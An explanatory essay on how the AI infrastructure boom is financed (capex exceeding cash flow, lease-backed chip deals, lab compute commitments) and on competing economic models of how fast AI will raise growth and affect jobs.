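Alphabet's capital expenditure (capex) had reached $132 billion when it reported its third-quarter results in 2026, exceeding its operating cash flow of $127.1 billion, according to IT-Online. A year earlier, it had $48.7 billion left after capex. Meta's capex exceeded its cash flow for the first time in the third quarter, and Amazon's exceeded its cash flow by $42.4 billion over 12 months. Microsoft still had cash left after capex.

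All five companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its life. A $40 billion data centre with a five-year life reduces profit by $8 billion a year, although the owner pays for it at the start. As these charges accumulate, they will reduce profits by larger amounts.

Investors have covered the shortfall so far. The five companies raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares in a little over five months, more than double the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Bank of America expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports. Morgan Stanley forecasts $2.9 trillion of data-centre spending worldwide through 2028, of which outside investors would have to supply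 $1.5 trillion, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

Oracle is the weakest of the five. In July, its credit rating was one notch above junk at S&P and two notches above at Moody's, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. The other four have strong balance sheets.

The labs have found ways to use other companies' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips without buying them. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

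Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5% and is repaid last. Investors also lent about $15.2 billion, with some protection from Google, to build five data centres for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme. From this, Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

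That seems right for 2026, but Broadcom and Google are most likely to have to pay on the guarantees if demand for AI falls. A fall would also hurt their own sales, so the guarantees would be worth least when lenders needed them.

The labs' commitments are also very large. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and the average through 2030 is around $106 billion a year. Anthropic's 2028 revenue target of $190–200 billion would comfortably cover that average. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its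 balance sheet at the end of September, which can delay a shortfall but not eliminate it.

Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy an asset and rely on its earnings to repay the debt. Such a deal can fail even when the asset is good, if the earnings arrive too late.

### Is this like the railways or the dot-com boom?

The AI build-out is on course to become the largest investment surge in history, according to Mint. Epoch AI found that computing infrastructure made up 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, more than IT investment contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

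A "useful bubble" in AI would leave less behind than the railways did, because AI chips age much faster than tracks. Railway tracks carried trains for generations, and the fibre-optic cable that telephone companies laid in the late 1990s carried the internet traffic of the 2000s. Epoch AI attributes $30 billion of a data centre's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt to computing equipment. If a crash left data centres half-used for five years, the next owners would inherit useful buildings and power connections, but most of the original money would have gone into chips that were nearly obsolete.

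But AI customers have been asking for more capacity than the labs can provide, while much of the dot-com fibre lay unused for years. The main builders also have large, profitable businesses, which most dot-com companies lacked. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Barron's that the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows that people will pay, and that existing data centres may be no riskier than an ordinary investment in shares. Her point applies less to capacity that companies have ordered for 2028 because they expect revenue to keep multiplying.

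Shareholders have been more worried. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in a day in October, a loss of roughly $500 billion in market value, even though it had just reported that its cloud revenue had doubled. In the summer, Barron's found that five companies supplying the build-out had returned an average of 100% since January, while the five companies paying for it had lost 3.6%. Investors were more confident that the money would be spent than that the companies spending it would earn it back.

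### What can spending show about the technology?

Capex and share prices are evidence only of what investors believe, and those beliefs take some work to infer. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40–50%. That much revenue would be extraordinary for a software company, but earning it would not require a system that can outdo a research field. An investor could therefore pay that price without expecting superintelligence, and another who did expect it could decline because they thought competition would drive down the price of AI services or governments would step in.

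A crash would likewise be poor evidence of a technical limit. Lenders could lose confidence because interest rates rose, Oracle missed a payment, or revenue grew 50% when borrowers needed 100% growth to repay their debt. Developers would then train smaller models than they had planned, and progress might slow for lack of money even if the scaling laws still held.

The slowdown would probably be uneven. Existing chips would keep running, and owners short of income would rent them out cheaply, which would help any lab that still had cash. Labs with fixed commitments would suffer most. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. But according to Tom's Hardware, it cannot cancel its main contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom just because it needs less compute.

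Strong sales of ordinary business software would help fund the search for more capable models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, less than half what it spent on R&D compute. Companies that bought help with code and paperwork were already paying for much of that search, whether or not they expected superintelligence.

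## Would AI change the economy at the pace of the internet, or much faster?

OpenAI and Anthropic together collect about $131 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of the world economy. Customers presumably get more out of AI than they pay for it, but most of the world's work has changed little. The spread of broadband added about one percentage point a year to American growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). An extra point a year for a decade makes an economy about 10% larger than it would have been, which is a fair measure of an internet-sized change. In the most extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists published in September 2026, growth reaches 15.4% a year, which would double the economy in under five years.

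### From invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. A better model, they argue, is only an invention. Somebody has to build a useful product from it, which they call innovation. People and firms then have to start using the product, and organisations, laws and habits have to change around it. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan listed what slows each stage:

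| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor built on the model | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

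Faster research directly speeds up only the first stage. The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers often learn what is wrong with a product only when people use it. Self-driving cars, for example, needed decades of this kind of learning.

We can't learn much about the later stages from the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months, but AI as Normal Technology points out that it had only about 200 million a year later. These figures are old, and demand for tokens has since grown about tenfold a year.

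### Why electric factories took forty years

The main historical example is the slow electrification of factories. Inventors had a practical light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881. But the economic historian Paul David (1990) showed that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and that the share took about two more decades to reach half. Only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, and electricity did not noticeably raise productivity growth until the 1920s, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!).

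A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one big engine, through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines according to their need for power rather than the order of the work. At first they just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity barely improved, according to History News Network. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building to suit the work. That usually meant a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran.

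Steam took even longer to raise productivity. IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were such a small part of the economy. Computers raised productivity sooner than steam had. Mint's *AI's productivity promise* argues that the delay has shortened with each major technology, and expects it to be much shorter for AI because people already have fast connections and smartphones. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will take forty years. But firms still have to reorganise. For example, a report that AI writes in ten minutes may still take two weeks to get through the same four approvals.

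### Where mistakes are expensive

Adoption is slowest where an error can kill someone or lose a court case. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the essay, notes that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. A hospital can't learn by trial and error as freely as a website operator can, and it needs to know who is responsible for a bad decision.

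Medicine also shows how adoption figures can mislead. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor add that faster work may not help society much in some fields, such as law, where both sides in a lawsuit may use the time they save to write more documents.

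Software engineering is a harder test of the argument, because AI is strongest there and few regulations stand in the way. AI was writing most code by mid-2026, yet Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that employment of software engineers was still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He and Kapoor explain this in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026). Engineers spend about a third of their time deciding what to build, a third writing code, and a third delivering the product, which includes checking it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI has shrunk only the time spent writing code. If that took no time, an engineer could do at most one and a half times as much work. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so either AI was also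 saving some of them time on the other parts or they were overestimating its help.

Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone will not take over those other parts, because a person has to be accountable for the result. That is plausible, but accountability does not determine how many people a company needs. One engineer might be accountable for the work of a hundred agents, much as one manager is accountable for a factory.

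### Does slow adoption make a technology normal?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of several replies to *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that the original paper's forecast for the labour market of 2035 is probably closer to right than wrong, but argues that slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about the technology. It argues that AI can spread gradually and still be unlike any earlier technology, because earlier inventions helped people act on their decisions, while AI can do more and more of the thinking itself. It also objects that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software, and so probably miss the heaviest use.

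In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything better than people can. If it will, theahura argues, no work will need people. The blogger thinks no ability is safe, because AI companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train on the recordings. But theahura leaves out timing, which is most of what Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about, and assumes that customers never prefer a human.

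In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) warns that people tend to choose comforting historical comparisons. Electrification is one, because we know it turned out well. His warning is a reason to distrust that analogy, but not a reason to expect AI to change the economy faster.

New firms could speed up AI's effect on the economy. Mounk suggested to Narayanan that companies built around AI from the start might leave much more of the judgement to it than existing ones can. A start-up has no established way of working to replace. New firms should make the most difference in software and marketing, where anyone can start a business, and the least in hospitals and banking, which require licences.

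Citadel Securities, a trading firm, makes the related argument that a technology that improves itself does not spread at an accelerating rate, because people and institutions still adopt it slowly (discussed in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*, 2026). That holds for the economy as a whole, but for AI to speed up AI research, only the labs have to adopt it, and they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in September 2025 that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, although they expect outside limits to remain.

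### Multiplying tasks by savings

Economists have tried to put numbers on these arguments. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT used a short formula:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27% on such tasks, or 14.4% of total costs. The result is

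4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

over the whole decade, less than a tenth of what broadband's extra point a year would add.

The formula is sound for small changes, but its inputs are based on the AI of 2023. If AI took on 30% of tasks and halved their cost, the formula would give 15%. It also counts only savings on existing work, leaving out new products and faster science.

Large changes need a different calculation. Imagine a clinic with ten staff, three of whom write reports while seven see patients. If AI writes the reports for nothing, all ten can see patients, and the clinic treats 43% more people (10 ÷ 7). Making the AI a thousand times better at reports adds nothing further. For a whole economy that needs its tasks in fixed proportions,

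output = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/m]

where s is the share of work that AI takes over and m is how many times more productive it makes that work. It is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work AI takes over | Output if AI makes that work 10 times as productive | Output if 1,000 times | Extra growth per year if the 1,000-fold gain takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 3.6% |
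| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 7.2% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 26% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 57% |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times | about 100% |

The table assumes that displaced workers immediately take up the remaining tasks and that there are enough buildings, machines and materials for them. Output rises most when the last few tasks are automated. Raising the automated share of work from 30% to 50% increases output by less than half, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases output about ninefold.

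Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices at lightning speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but this might take decades. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads the article as a case for modest effects until then. (After finishing it, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.)

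A second paper by Jones, written with Christopher Tonetti, gives very different estimates depending on how fast automation spreads. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes its estimate that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. They all accept that weak links exist and disagree mainly about how long those links will last.

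### When output can buy more workers

In an ordinary economy, companies can buy more machines, but the number of workers grows slowly. Each new machine eventually adds less to output, because there are too few people to operate them all. If AI and robots could do every job, that limit would disappear, and the economy could use its output to expand everything needed for production.

Suppose that $100 of machines, including the AI that runs them, produces $80 of goods a year. The owners put half of that into new machines, and $10 worth of the old ones wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $40 − $10 = $30, or 30% a year, and output grows at the same rate, doubling in less than three years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the core argument of *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They add that some of the new AI workers would do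 research, so technology would improve too and growth would keep accelerating.

GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The model produces explosive growth if automation goes far enough.

These results follow largely from the assumption that AI can replace labour almost everywhere. If 99% of work were automated, output could still grow to a hundred times today's level, which would take over 17 years even at 30% annual growth. But an AI confined to computers would leave people doing the building, nursing and cooking. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and found explosive growth plausible, but thought high confidence in it was unjustified. Much of their doubt concerned physical bottlenecks and how strictly governments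 would regulate.

### Very cheap intelligence of today's quality

Cognitive Industrialization, the scenario in which the best models only get cheaper to run, lies between these extremes. The fourfold yearly fall in cost that Genewein and colleagues assume combines two trends: each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third. Together that is a 4.5-fold fall, which they round down to four. Over ten years it compounds to a factor of about a million (4¹⁰), but the date depends heavily on the yearly rate:

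| Yearly fall in cost | Time for a $1 billion job to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 20 years |
| 4-fold | 10 years |
| 13-fold | 5.4 years |

The price of reaching a fixed score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has recently fallen 13-fold a year on average. Some of that drop came from competition between sellers, so the pace may not last. If prices fell fourfold a year instead, an effort like OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which cost millions of dollars, would cost a few dollars in ten years.

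Making AI cheaper would soon stop raising output much, because the work AI can't do would limit further gains. If today's AI could take over 30% of all work, the first tenfold fall in cost would raise output by 37%, and all later falls combined would add only another six percentage points. A larger gain would have to come from work that nobody does now because it costs too much, such as searching every widely used program for security flaws or testing thousands of existing drugs in simulation against rare diseases. The Bennett School of Public Policy complains that economists studying AI rarely ask what people will want the extra productivity for, and in this scenario the size of the change depends on that.

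Genewein and colleagues list reasons the savings might be smaller. The useful work may require larger models, or labs may keep the compute for research. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both use a thousand times as much AI without either side gaining much advantage.

### What businesses and workers have seen so far

Estimates of business adoption vary widely. Fewer than one in five American business establishments used AI in early 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety*. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, a Turkish article, cites research in which 89% of organisations used it somewhere. Most of the gap may be due to size, since even a corner shop counts as an establishment, while surveys of organisations tend to reach bigger ones. Only 6% of the organisations credited AI with at least 5% of their operating profit. About three-quarters of the companies with strong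 results had redesigned their work around AI, compared with about a quarter of the rest. That fits the story of the electric factory, though well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money.

AI has raised productivity on some tasks. HuffPost Greece cites a study, published in 2025, of 5,172 customer-service workers in which AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The less experienced workers gained most. But if such work makes up 2% of an economy, a 15% gain adds only 0.3% to output. Mint reported in November 2026 that productivity gains across whole economies had yet to appear.

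The evidence on jobs is more worrying. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. Anthropic (2026) also cites evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

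The report names AI as a possible cause, but the timing raises doubts. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and few companies could have reorganised around it. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Block, a payments company that cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, had more than tripled its staff in those years. AI as Normal Technology found that Snap also cited AI for cuts that followed pressure from an activist investor. These causes explain the beginning of the decline better than its continuation three years later, when AI was far more capable. The gap also comes from reduced hiring, which is what we would expect if companies gave new work to AI and kept their existing staff.

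Call centres give clearer evidence. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries as chatbots spread. Companies may have moved some of those jobs abroad, but that would not reduce the world total. But phone menus and apps were already replacing calls. The Philippine industry association also says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025. If every agent became 15% more productive and the number of calls stayed the same, employment would fall by 13%. The actual fall is less than half of that, so either many centres don't yet use AI well or customers are asking for more help. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually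 at lower pay.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are adopting generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is boring. That is a fair description of 2026, judging by the evidence for whole economies.

### Which signs would point to something larger?

Anthropic's scenarios are a useful guide to what to look for. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI automates a growing share of office and other cognitive work, and displaced workers have to search for other jobs. The table combines figures for 2030 from the Bennett School and from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

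| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work that uses AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| Extra GDP due to AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | little change | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth, which is less than the internet did. In the extreme scenario, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes, AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge task, but about two-thirds of the economy's work remains outside its reach. By the weak-link formula, free AI labour on that scale could raise output by just under 50%, so the scenario's rapid growth could not last unless AI moved into physical work or greatly sped up research.

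Unemployment would differ little between the first two scenarios. American unemployment was below 5% in May 2026 and would be 4.6% in the substantial case. GDP growth would distinguish them better, but building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone benefits from what they produce. Growth in output per hour outside the AI industry would be better evidence. An extra percentage point a year would match the internet's effect, while three or more extra points for several years in a row would be hard to reconcile with a change of that size.

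White-collar work may give an earlier signal. If companies produce much more legal, financial and administrative work with fewer people, AI is probably replacing labour. If output stagnates along with employment, weak demand is a better explanation. The number of agents one person can be responsible for would also matter, as would whether small new firms start taking customers from companies a hundred times their size.

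GDP could miss part of a large change. As Faster, Please! points out, people in richer societies have tended to choose shorter working weeks and earlier retirement. They also spend more of their income on health care, education and other services that depend on human time. If AI did half the office work and everyone took Fridays off, GDP might still grow at an ordinary rate. Working hours and the prices of AI-made services would then reveal more of the change than GDP.
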